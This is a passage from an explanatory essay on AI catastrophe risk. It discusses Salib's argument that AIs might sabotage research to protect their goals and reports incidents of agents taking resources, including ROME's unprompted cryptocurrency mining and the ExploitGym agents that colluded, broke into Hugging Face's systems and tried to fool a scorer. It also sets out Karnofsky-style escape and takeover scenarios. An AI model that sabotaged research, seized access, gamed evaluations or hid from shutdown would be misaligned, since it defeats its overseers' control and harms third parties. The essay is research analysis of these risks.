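Even if every AI wanted to avoid self-improvement, competition might push them into it, much as AI companies justify racing ahead by pointing to their rivals. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people. They might be able to show each other their code, and exact copies might be able to predict each other's choices. The first AIs capable of self-improvement would also be few, which makes agreement easier.

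AI systems might even stop people from building better AI. Salib suggests that they could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead to dead ends. They would have an extra motive for this, since people tend to stop running old models once better ones are available.

This kind of safety is not very comforting, because AIs that could secretly sabotage every leading laboratory would already be largely beyond human control. Their resistance would also have to work everywhere, because a single AI that didn't care about preserving its goals could start improving itself while the others held back.

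### Gans's paperclip maker

An earlier economic model leads to a similar conclusion from narrower assumptions. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines a "jungle" economy in which stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. An AI that only wants to make paperclips starts with no strength but can use resources to gain some. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps gaining strength until it has taken everything.

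Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip maker now has the same control problem as the people who built it. A power-seeking AI would become stronger than the paperclip maker, take its resources and use them to gain more power. If the paperclip maker could make 100 paperclips by itself and none after switching on the power-seeker, it would leave the power-seeker off.

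In Gans's model, the paperclip-making AI would still switch on research AIs that look for better ways to make paperclips, because these research AIs can't seize anything. It therefore keeps improving its technology, whereas Salib's AI would pause most kinds of improvement. Gans concludes that the paperclip maker can't make people worse off, since it can get more resources only through voluntary trade.

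Gans asks whether the paperclip maker could design a power-seeker to hand over what it gathered and then stop. He answers that the power-seeker could never be certain it had finished, so it might keep accumulating power to be safe. But he concedes that the danger returns if one AI can become more powerful by itself while keeping its original goals. Salib considers it highly debatable that self-improvement would require specialised AIs, and his own argument doesn't depend on this. Research and power are also harder to separate in practice than in the model. For example, an AI that gets better at finding flaws in software can use that skill to fix programs or to break into computers.

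### Why proving a successor safe is hard

An AI might still improve itself if it could prove that its successor would be safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this possibility through "tiling agents", which build successors that share their important properties, much as floor tiles repeat a pattern.

Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving that the action is safe by its own standards. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. To approve the successor, the AI needs to know not only that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it, but also that whatever the successor proves is true. Because they use the same logic, the AI would have to prove that its own logic can be trusted.

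Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents an AI from proving in general that whatever its successor proves is true, if both use the same logical system. A system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. If it could prove this for every statement, it could prove anything, including falsehoods. The AI could check each of the successor's proofs in advance, but then it would have to think of everything the successor would, and there would be little point in building something smarter.

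The AI could trust a successor that used a weaker logic, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds, though these had strange side effects. One made the AI believe that a standard theory of mathematics contained a contradiction.

The difficulty is much less serious for an AI that doesn't insist on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) report Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They also sketch results in which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties over time. Löb's theorem makes a guarantee hard to get, but an AI might be willing to build a successor without one.

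### When improvement would be worth the risk

Whether an AI should risk building a successor depends partly on its own chance of achieving its goal. Suppose that chance is only 10% because people will probably replace it soon. It could build a successor with an 80% chance of success but only a 30% chance of sharing its goal. If a successor with different goals would be worthless to it, building one gives it a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% chance, which is better than 10%. An AI with a 60% chance of succeeding by itself would do better not to build one.

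The prospect of replacement that Salib describes therefore gives an AI a motive to obstruct research, but it also means the AI has less to lose by gambling on a successor.

Some improvements, such as a faster processor or a better search tool, can make an AI more effective without retraining it, so they pose very little risk to its goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk. But he thinks building it might require something like a chip factory, which people could notice and stop, and that running much faster might change an AI's priorities. The first objection is weaker if the AI can rent computers, and a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to change what it wants. Improvements like these might run out before they caused an intelligence explosion, but they could still make an AI considerably more capable.

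An AI could also test a successor before giving it any power, or make small changes and undo those that went wrong. This would reduce the danger without removing it, since a successor with different goals might hide them during the tests and resist being changed back.

Salib's argument also requires an AI to have lasting goals. An AI that only wants to finish its current task has little reason to care what a later system will want. But the usual argument for self-improvement has the same weakness, because such an AI may also have little reason to become more capable. It might still improve itself because someone asked it to.

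### Has the predicted plateau arrived?

Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human level, meaning they could do every cognitive task about as well as an average person. At that level, they would see the risk of self-improvement but be unable to solve alignment. He qualified this prediction with "at least if the AIs have any say" and warned that people might push AI past that level themselves. On a Lawfare podcast, he said only that the danger from recursive self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" than the standard story suggests if AIs learned to see the risk first.

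When Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, the leading models could explain the risk but weren't very good at machine-learning research. They have since become much better at it, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's AI R&D shows. Nobody has found a general solution to alignment. In these respects, the situation resembles the stage at which Salib expected AIs to hold back from improving themselves, yet progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up.

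This doesn't refute his prediction, because its conditions haven't been met. It is unclear whether current systems are at human level in his sense, since their abilities are so uneven. More importantly, people, not AIs, still decide whether the next round of improvement goes ahead, even though *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes a gradual shift from people writing all the code to AI agents that delegate work to other agents.

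Experience so far suggests that an AI's ability to explain the risk isn't enough to make it refuse the work. The AI may have no lasting goals to protect, or its training to be helpful may matter more. A fair test of Salib's prediction would require AIs that could choose whether to build a successor. Companies that want faster research may never allow that choice, since they can retrain a reluctant model until it cooperates.

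## Have AI systems sought resources they were not given?

AI systems have taken resources that nobody gave them. During training, an agent called ROME used its developers' chips to mine cryptocurrency, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Whether these events support instrumental convergence depends on why the agents acted as they did.

An agent that seeks a resource only as a means to something else should take it when it would help and not otherwise. An agent that keeps taking it regardless may have learned a habit or come to value the resource for itself, like the AI in Salib's example that collected every key although half were useless. It may also be copying something from its training text, with no purpose.

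Researchers can tell a system to get a resource and see whether it succeeds, which measures ability but not inclination. They can also look through ordinary training or use for cases where a system took resources without being asked. Such cases show that the behaviour happens, but the cause is often hard to find because nobody controlled the conditions. Researchers can also contrive a situation in which taking a resource would help, and vary the details to see what triggers the behaviour. The rates from these contrived tests don't apply to ordinary use, and a prompt that hints at the behaviour may produce it.

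### Can they do it when told to?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models could copy themselves across the internet. A copy needs a computer to run on, so a system that replicates has to acquire resources. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, tests the skills needed for replication separately. A summary by the law firm CMS lists obtaining compute and money among these skills, and BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists passing identity checks.

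AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that success rates on its replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. That doesn't mean a model had a 60% chance of replicating. If replication took five steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each one, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time, unless it could retry failed steps.

The tests are also easier than operating on the real internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources.

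AISI had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously, and the UK government said that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, because testing a model by telling it to obtain compute can't show whether it would have done so unasked.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency

ROME is an open-source agent for software work and similar tasks. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning on tasks in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). They describe the mining in their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025).

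During training, an AI agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the chips assigned to its training to mining cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it. The team began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at times when the agent was using tools and running code. The team then found from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

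ROME had no obvious use for the money that mining produces, so its mining is not a clear case of instrumental convergence, even though money would help with almost any goal. Its rewards depended on completing tasks, and mining took computing power away from that work. The developers call these events "instrumental side effects", but the term is contradictory because an instrumental action serves a goal and a side effect does not.

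Imitation is a simpler explanation. Criminals who break into servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, and a model trained on huge amounts of code and technical discussion has probably seen their scripts and their victims' reports. An agent that tries many commands during training might reproduce some of that material without any plan to use the money.

The case is good evidence that an agent can divert resources without instructions, but weak evidence that this one did so in pursuit of a goal. The developers don't report how often the mining happened, what the agent wrote beforehand or who would have received the money. Their account rules out the prompts as the cause, but not something in the files or software the agent was working with.

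The developers responded by building tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding job that subtly steers the agent towards altering protected system files, and by training the model on examples of safe behaviour. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the sandbox system that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to train its agents, examines a related problem, behaviour that compromises tasks or disrupts the environments they run in, though this need not involve taking resources.

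### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident is much better documented. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation.

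About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these broke into parts of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI reports that the agents took login credentials, four private code repositories, limited internal data and private files from another hacking benchmark. They also gained administrator access to some of Hugging Face's computing clusters. These all count as resources in the sense used here.

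The agents had also gotten into new computers under real conditions and kept their access for about two days, which AISI's models had struggled to do a year earlier.

#### What were they after?

In an early account in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were seeking solutions from Hugging Face's datasets so that they could pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own report told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do.

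In August, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published a more detailed account after spending six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. It concluded that most of the agents aimed less to find answers than to learn how the scoring worked.

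The agents had already worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. They aimed to use Hugging Face's data to learn how to fool it. But OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes.

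The investigators used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Most agents had several.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
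| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

These figures are rough. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels closely, and they warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced the labels, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. The model had also taken part in the attack. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what caused an action.

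The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials come closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Many agents couldn't explain exactly how the attack would help them and were just looking for something useful. The investigators paraphrase one as reasoning that "generic capabilities" might benefit its peers. That agent was looking for things with many uses before it had a particular use in mind.

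#### Did they stop when it stopped helping?

To some extent, they have. The agent that organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own target program. When other agents searched and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Some agents just noted that their stolen credentials had stopped working and waited.

Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, so nobody knows how long they would have continued. On 13 July, some of the remaining agents gained administrator access to a software store inside OpenAI. The investigators don't know what, if anything, the agents did with it.

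OpenAI says that on 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had gathered and left behind, and used it to regain administrator access. Resources can therefore build up across a group of agents even if no single agent tries to accumulate them.

#### Agents that gave up their own runs

Survival is another standard example of a convergent instrumental goal, but some of these agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks or end their runs, so that the others could learn from the result. One agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," while it still had a very large budget left.

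That agent thought it had already lost its chance of a good score because its transcript contained evidence of cheating. Survival had been useful to it only as a means to a score, so it had little reason left to preserve itself, which fits the theory quite well. But the theory doesn't predict that the agent would help others succeed, since that did nothing for its own result. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to collaborate with other agents, and this training probably carried over to agents the model was never meant to encounter.

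### Changing the instructions

The transcripts can't show whether the same agents would have behaved this way under other conditions. After the incident, OpenAI built a contrived test to find out. The test gives models ExploitGym tasks and measures how readily they break into computer systems outside the task.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products instead of the brief, generic instructions it uses for research models. The instructions for its coding product encourage models to stay within bounds and avoid causing harm.

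A strong and general tendency to seek resources should be harder to switch off than that. But the comparison changes the instructions and the software together, so it's unclear which matters more. It also gives only a relative rate, and many incidents could remain even after a large drop. If 1 run in 20 had broken into an outside system under the old conditions, a 100-fold drop would leave 1 in 2,000, or about ten break-ins if 20,000 agents each did one run.

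ExploitGym partly encourages the behaviour, because a model told to hack one program may readily go on to hack another. However, the prompt also restricted agents to the specified weakness and included a claim that any other approach would fail. The agents still spent days looking for shortcuts that the prompt forbade.

### Which explanation fits best?

Pressure to score well explains most of what happened at Hugging Face. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, many of which may be impossible. They make up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join in when they could reason for longer, which gave them more time to run out of legitimate ideas.

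The models had learned in training that going out of bounds could earn a reward. OpenAI describes an agent that had to set a social media post's update time but had no tool for doing so. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack and found that this sort of probing had become more common as training went on.

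Scoring pressure and instrumental convergence are compatible explanations. Scoring pressure explains the agents' goal, which was to pass the test, and instrumental convergence explains why they sought access that might help them pass. In May, two months before the attack, an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't reach the online files it needed, so it tried to get internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Another left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Neither task was about hacking, but each agent tried to get something it needed to finish, which is a simple form of resource acquisition.

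Faulty tests made the incident more likely. OpenAI had unintentionally given agents impossible tasks, and the barriers meant to keep the agents apart didn't work. These faults gave agents a motive and an opportunity to attack, but they don't explain why so many did. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time, more than 90% joined the attack. Agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. One admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

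Imitation seems to explain ROME's mining better than it explains the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents may have learned their methods, and even their talk of sacrifice, from human writing, but they adapted their actions to the details of their tasks and changed their plans when one failed. ROME's developers report nothing that shows its mining served a task in this way.

The evidence is weakest for a general tendency to gain resources whatever the task. The best signs of one are ROME's mining and the 44 agents in the table that explored opportunistically. But changing the instructions made a very large difference, and at least some agents stopped pursuing what they couldn't use. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training, so a broader tendency remains possible. A narrow habit could also become a general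 one if training keeps rewarding agents for taking whatever they need across thousands of different tasks.

### What nobody has reported

None of these accounts describes an agent that accumulated resources for their own sake over a sustained period. ROME's developers don't report that it saved or spent any money, or that it mined according to a long-term plan. OpenAI's agents collected credentials and access in order to pass a test. Neither August report describes them copying their own model to the servers they reached, or building up money or compute for later use.

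However, these agents had little chance to do any of that. Each was working on one task, and even the longest runs lasted only days, so they had no reason to save resources for the long term. The agent that started the message board came closest to a longer project when it saw its budget running out and passed its notes to another agent with the same task and much more time left.

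## Could AI cause a catastrophe without improving itself?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they improved themselves first. A catastrophe, meaning the death of a large part of humanity or a permanent loss of human control, would require far more than a break-in, but it might not require self-improvement.

The classic argument has five premises: AI can improve AI, the gains compound, the AI has reason to seek improvement and resources, its goals are misaligned, and people can't stop it. Any catastrophe requires some version of the last premise, because people would stop the harm if they could. The other four are less essential. Many copies of an AI no smarter than a person might act together against humanity. Companies might build a far more capable AI through ordinary research and bigger training runs. People might gradually give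 up their influence to AI, or somebody might do enormous damage with a specialised AI tool. None of these scenarios requires AI to improve AI, and some don't require the AI to be misaligned.

### Many copies of a human-level AI

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers. He sets aside why AIs would attack people and asks whether they would win. He imagines AIs that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do and are no more intelligent than that.

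Training a model usually takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI therefore already has enough chips to run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (running cost per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running a copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute used for training could then run roughly 320 million copies for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds), which is about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Because copies don't sleep or take weekends off, they would work as many hours as 1.4 billion people who each work 2,000 hours a year.

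Other assumptions give very different numbers:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Running cost per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 320,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^15 | 32,000 |

The last row describes the workforce of a large company, which could hardly rival humanity. The running cost could easily be high, because models now often reason at length before answering, and the first AI to match people at most work might need a lot of compute for each task.

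In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the chips it had for running its models. Those chips could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a piece of text slightly shorter than a word). GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could match the daily work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined this with an estimate based on how fast people think and arrived at 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do.

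Forecasts for the near future are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. The projection assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency during a period of automated research, so it partly depends on the self-improvement loop.

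Without recursive self-improvement, the first human-level AI seems more likely to run as millions of copies than as hundreds of millions. Karnofsky still expects the number to keep growing, because AI workers would earn money that could pay for more chips. Companies would buy many of these chips because it would be profitable, and this wouldn't require the AI to become any cleverer.

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the AIs by switching off their servers. In his scenario, the AIs would mostly behave well while they spread through the economy, and would meanwhile try to secure a base that nobody could shut down. They might persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or exploit security holes to run on a company's servers while those servers appeared to be doing their normal work. From that base they could earn money, develop weapons and recruit more allies.

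Running only a few AIs wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If companies kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, an escaped copy could use the rest if it could break into them.

The weakest step in Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that the AIs would work together against people. Hundreds of millions of copies working for different customers would have to agree on a goal, hide it and choose a moment to act. Copies of one model share their training, so they may also share flaws. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they were all under pressure from the same benchmark, and at least one still refused. A conspiracy across a whole economy would give people many more chances to find a copy that refused or exposed the others.

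### A powerful system that people built

An AI that was much better than people at the right tasks wouldn't need such large numbers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also have "strategic awareness", meaning that their plans draw on a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining power over people would achieve. This starting point doesn't depend on how the systems became so capable.

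People could produce such a system by continuing what they already do. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used, it will be 64 to 125 times larger in three years. AI now helps with much of the research, but people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" at OpenAI, according to a company post that Fortune (2026) quoted in September. High-level research planning was a minimal share of the work OpenAI's researchers gave to AI.

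An AI might also become able to overpower people before it could improve itself much. In the blog post *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, AlexMennen (2017) pointed out that the order depends on which skills come first. An AI that was only somewhat superhuman might find a weakness no person would have thought of, or it might be better at building machines than at designing AI. He noted that AI was not yet good at programming AI, so that skill might come late.

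That guess now looks wrong, because AI research seems to be one of the areas where AI is advancing fastest. His general point still holds, since AI has become good at hacking at about the same time, and nobody knows how much skill at hacking, persuasion or engineering would be enough to overpower people. An AI might also avoid improving itself because, as Salib argues, its successor might not share its goals, and still be dangerous with the abilities it already has.

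This route depends on the AI having misaligned goals and a reason to gain power. People would also have to fail to stop it, even though human-led progress gives them a chance to test each model before they build the next. They would most likely fail because the AI hides its goals during testing, or because its developers notice a dangerous ability but release the model anyway to stay ahead of close rivals.

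### Growth that stops can still be too fast

AI's effect on research could fall anywhere between no help at all and runaway growth. For example, AI might speed up research by a fixed amount and then never speed it up further.

As Ord pointed out, a constant tenfold speed-up would pack ten years of progress into one. That is enough to make many of the procedures people rely on too slow to work. If a government takes 18 months to write a safety rule, the rule would take effect 15 years of ordinary progress out of date, rather than 18 months. By the time a two-month safety test finished, the tested model would be 20 months of ordinary progress behind the newest one. Even if the speed-up lasted only a year, AI would end up nine years ahead of where people had expected.

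This case requires AI to be able to improve AI, since companies couldn't hire enough people to work ten times as fast, but it doesn't require the gains to compound. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, which predicts that the feedback will weaken as research gets harder, still says that AI could have profound effects even if progress stopped at a somewhat superhuman level. The essay roughly estimates that the first company with human-level AI could run about 140,000 virtual researchers, which might do as much work as a million people because they would work around the clock and share what they learned.

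### Losing influence by degrees

The scenarios in *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, require neither a sudden attack nor fast progress. He begins by noting that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can soon find out which tactics reduce reported crime, but it has much more trouble finding out which ones prevent crime, because reports also fall when victims stop coming forward.

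AI would widen this gap by letting institutions try huge numbers of ways to improve their figures. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police might reduce complaints by hiding their failures. People would correct the measures for a while, but the system would eventually get too complicated for them to fix. People might also be getting richer, so they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely risk was a world where very few people understand the most important areas of life.

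The slow decline could end abruptly. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that seeks influence has good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful. Its results may look just like those of an AI that is only trying to do its job. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such influence-seeking AIs. If they became common, they might behave well until a war or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover from many systems failing at once. Good behaviour would then gain them nothing. He thought fast progress would make these problems worse, but he was worried even if progress took several years.

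Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) assume even less in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI scheming to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government that loses its soldiers' support may fall. If AI does all of this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want.

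This could happen during an economic boom. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP. If AI made the economy ten times larger while wages fell to 6% of GDP, workers would earn as much in total as before, but their share of output would be a tenth of what it was. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy, the same wages would buy less of both. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of economic influence "relative disempowerment" and the stage at which people struggle to meet basic needs "absolute disempowerment."

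Protecting people in one area could weaken their position in another. A government might replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which have less need to listen to their citizens. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would also risk losing to competitors that didn't.

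This argument does not depend on any of the first four premises. The catastrophe could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of risk as unintentional and involving many agents, and concludes that much of the effort to manage it would have to focus on how society adopts AI.

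The argument needs people to keep giving way, and the philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. In a small early sign of this, local opposition led to the cancellation of American data-centre projects. But Jedlička also thinks some of the worst disruption might come from how people react as advanced AI approaches, including major social conflict.

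He is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is only one possibility. His objection is less convincing as a reason to expect a good ending, because opposition has to win in many places at once. If nine of ten competing countries restrict AI in government and the army, the tenth may gain an advantage that forces the others to follow. People could also resist too late. A general strike is a serious threat today but would achieve little once AI did most of the work.

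### Misuse and accidents

An AI could cause a catastrophe without pursuing goals of its own if someone used it as a tool to do harm. A commenter on AlexMennen's post suggested that a relatively simple program could kill everybody by helping someone engineer large numbers of deadly viruses.

A user with a design for a virus would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make it, and tests may fail. These steps give other people a chance to notice. They offer less protection against cyberattacks, which can be carried out entirely on computers.

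People might also use AI to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a group could gain complete control of a country or an AI company with AI of only intermediate ability. They expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, since a takeover is easier when the AI is helping people who already have power. They write about an intelligence explosion, but the group would only need AI that is capable enough for the task and that its opponents don't have, regardless of whether people or machines made it that capable.

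If an automated system controls something dangerous, a wrong sensor reading or a mistake in its code may be enough to cause an accident. Most such accidents would be local, but one could become a catastrophe if the system controlled powerful weapons, or if thousands of connected systems had the same fault and failed together. The danger then depends on how much people have connected to the system, which may have little to do with how intelligent it is.

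### The case that slower growth is safer

People who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely often take that as a reason to worry less, and they have good arguments. The debate is usually about *takeoff*, the period between roughly human-level AI and AI that far exceeds people. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades.

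They point out that safety researchers today have to guess what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also have time to spread through society, as it has with climate change, which might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Competitors would have time to catch up with the leader, so a hidden flaw in one company's AI would be less likely to determine everyone's future.

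An AI that hadn't gone through an intelligence explosion would also be easier to handle. AlexMennen argues that its lead over people would be smaller, so a takeover attempt would be more likely to fail and containment would be more likely to work. People could monitor it and correct mistakes. A less capable AI would be worse at exploiting any difference between the goal people gave it and the goal they meant.

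Repeated correction could greatly reduce the number of dangerous flaws in AI systems. If each generation revealed half of the remaining flaws, and developers fixed those before building the next, only about 3% would be left after five generations. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning on both sides of the public debate, attributes this idea to the optimists, who expect developers to learn more at each stage and add safeguards as they go.

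High intelligence might not remove the need to wait for physical tests. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates agents that search for a solution among many hypotheses. On a hard problem, the superintelligent agent was 7.5 times as fast as an ordinary one, mostly because the ordinary agent wasted time on bad ideas. The superintelligent agent still needed 13 steps on the hard problem and 12 on an easier one. If each step were a week-long laboratory experiment, 13 steps would take three months, and people might notice what the agent was doing.

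#### Doubts about the benefits of time

Extra time helps only if people use it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a company deciding whether to slow down. If it did, it would reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it would also spend more months at each level, and the risk adds up over time. Suppose a company spends three months at a dangerous level with a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, or about 3% in all. If it slows down and spends twelve months there, the extra knowledge has to cut the monthly risk to below 0.25% for the delay to reduce the total risk.

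Slow progress may also leave nobody able to control the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the trade-off with a fast takeoff, which gives little warning but puts whoever builds the first powerful AI in complete control of the process, so they could in principle do everything right. A slow takeoff gives many opportunities to influence events, but no single place from which to control them.

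Warnings might not be clear enough either. Christiano thinks that if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into doing more. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, which often has warning signs but can still move quickly from peace to fighting once people see a chance of winning. He also doubts that rival AIs would protect people by keeping each other in check, since they might all do better by cooperating against humanity.

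*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes nearly everything optimists hope for: progress is smooth, the first powerful AIs are moderately kind, and defences against runaway systems work. It still predicts, though without much confidence, that most ordinary people will die out within 10 to 80 years. It argues that because AIs can copy and modify themselves, selection will favour those that grab more resources, since they will leave more descendants. Unless somebody builds a permanent safeguard early, these AIs will gradually outcompete the kind ones.

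That prediction depends on the AIs varying enough for selection to favor some over others. If they could copy their values exactly and agree to stop greedy newcomers, the kind ones might stay in charge. According to the post, this would be a solution, but they would have to act before greedy AIs became too common. The argument is a good reason not to treat a safe first decade as a permanent success, but it is a much weaker basis for forecasting when people would die out.

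People who expect AI to progress gradually can still fear a catastrophe soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that Christiano, who had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually, now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One researcher's change of mind doesn't show that he is right about the risk.

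#### Which dangers would slower growth reduce?

The argument that slower growth is safer is strongest when the threat is a single powerful system built by scaling. People would have more time to test each version, and rivals would have systems of similar strength to defend themselves with. The danger would remain if models learned to behave well only during tests, because a longer series of misleading results would give people false confidence.

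Slow progress works less well as a protection against many copies of an AI acting together. More time would help people find out whether copies cooperate against their users, and using several different models would make a conspiracy harder. But slow progress also gives companies time to install AI widely, which gives the copies more systems to control. The benefit probably depends on whether companies use the time to look for such cooperation or only to sell more AI.

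The scenario in which people gradually lose influence to AI depends little on self-improvement, because it already assumes slow change. A longer transition would give voters and unions more time to resist while they still had power, but it would also give everyone more time to get used to depending on machines.

Without self-improvement, the risk of misuse could rise or fall. Governments would have longer to prepare vaccines, secure computer systems and restrict dangerous tools. But competition among many companies, which lowers the risk of one AI dominating, also gives more people access to a dangerous one, because anyone who wants to cause harm can turn to the least careful company.

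Delaying superintelligence could greatly reduce some of these risks and leave others almost unchanged. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project called in July for a delay until 2040 so that the world would be ready.

### How many resources would it take?

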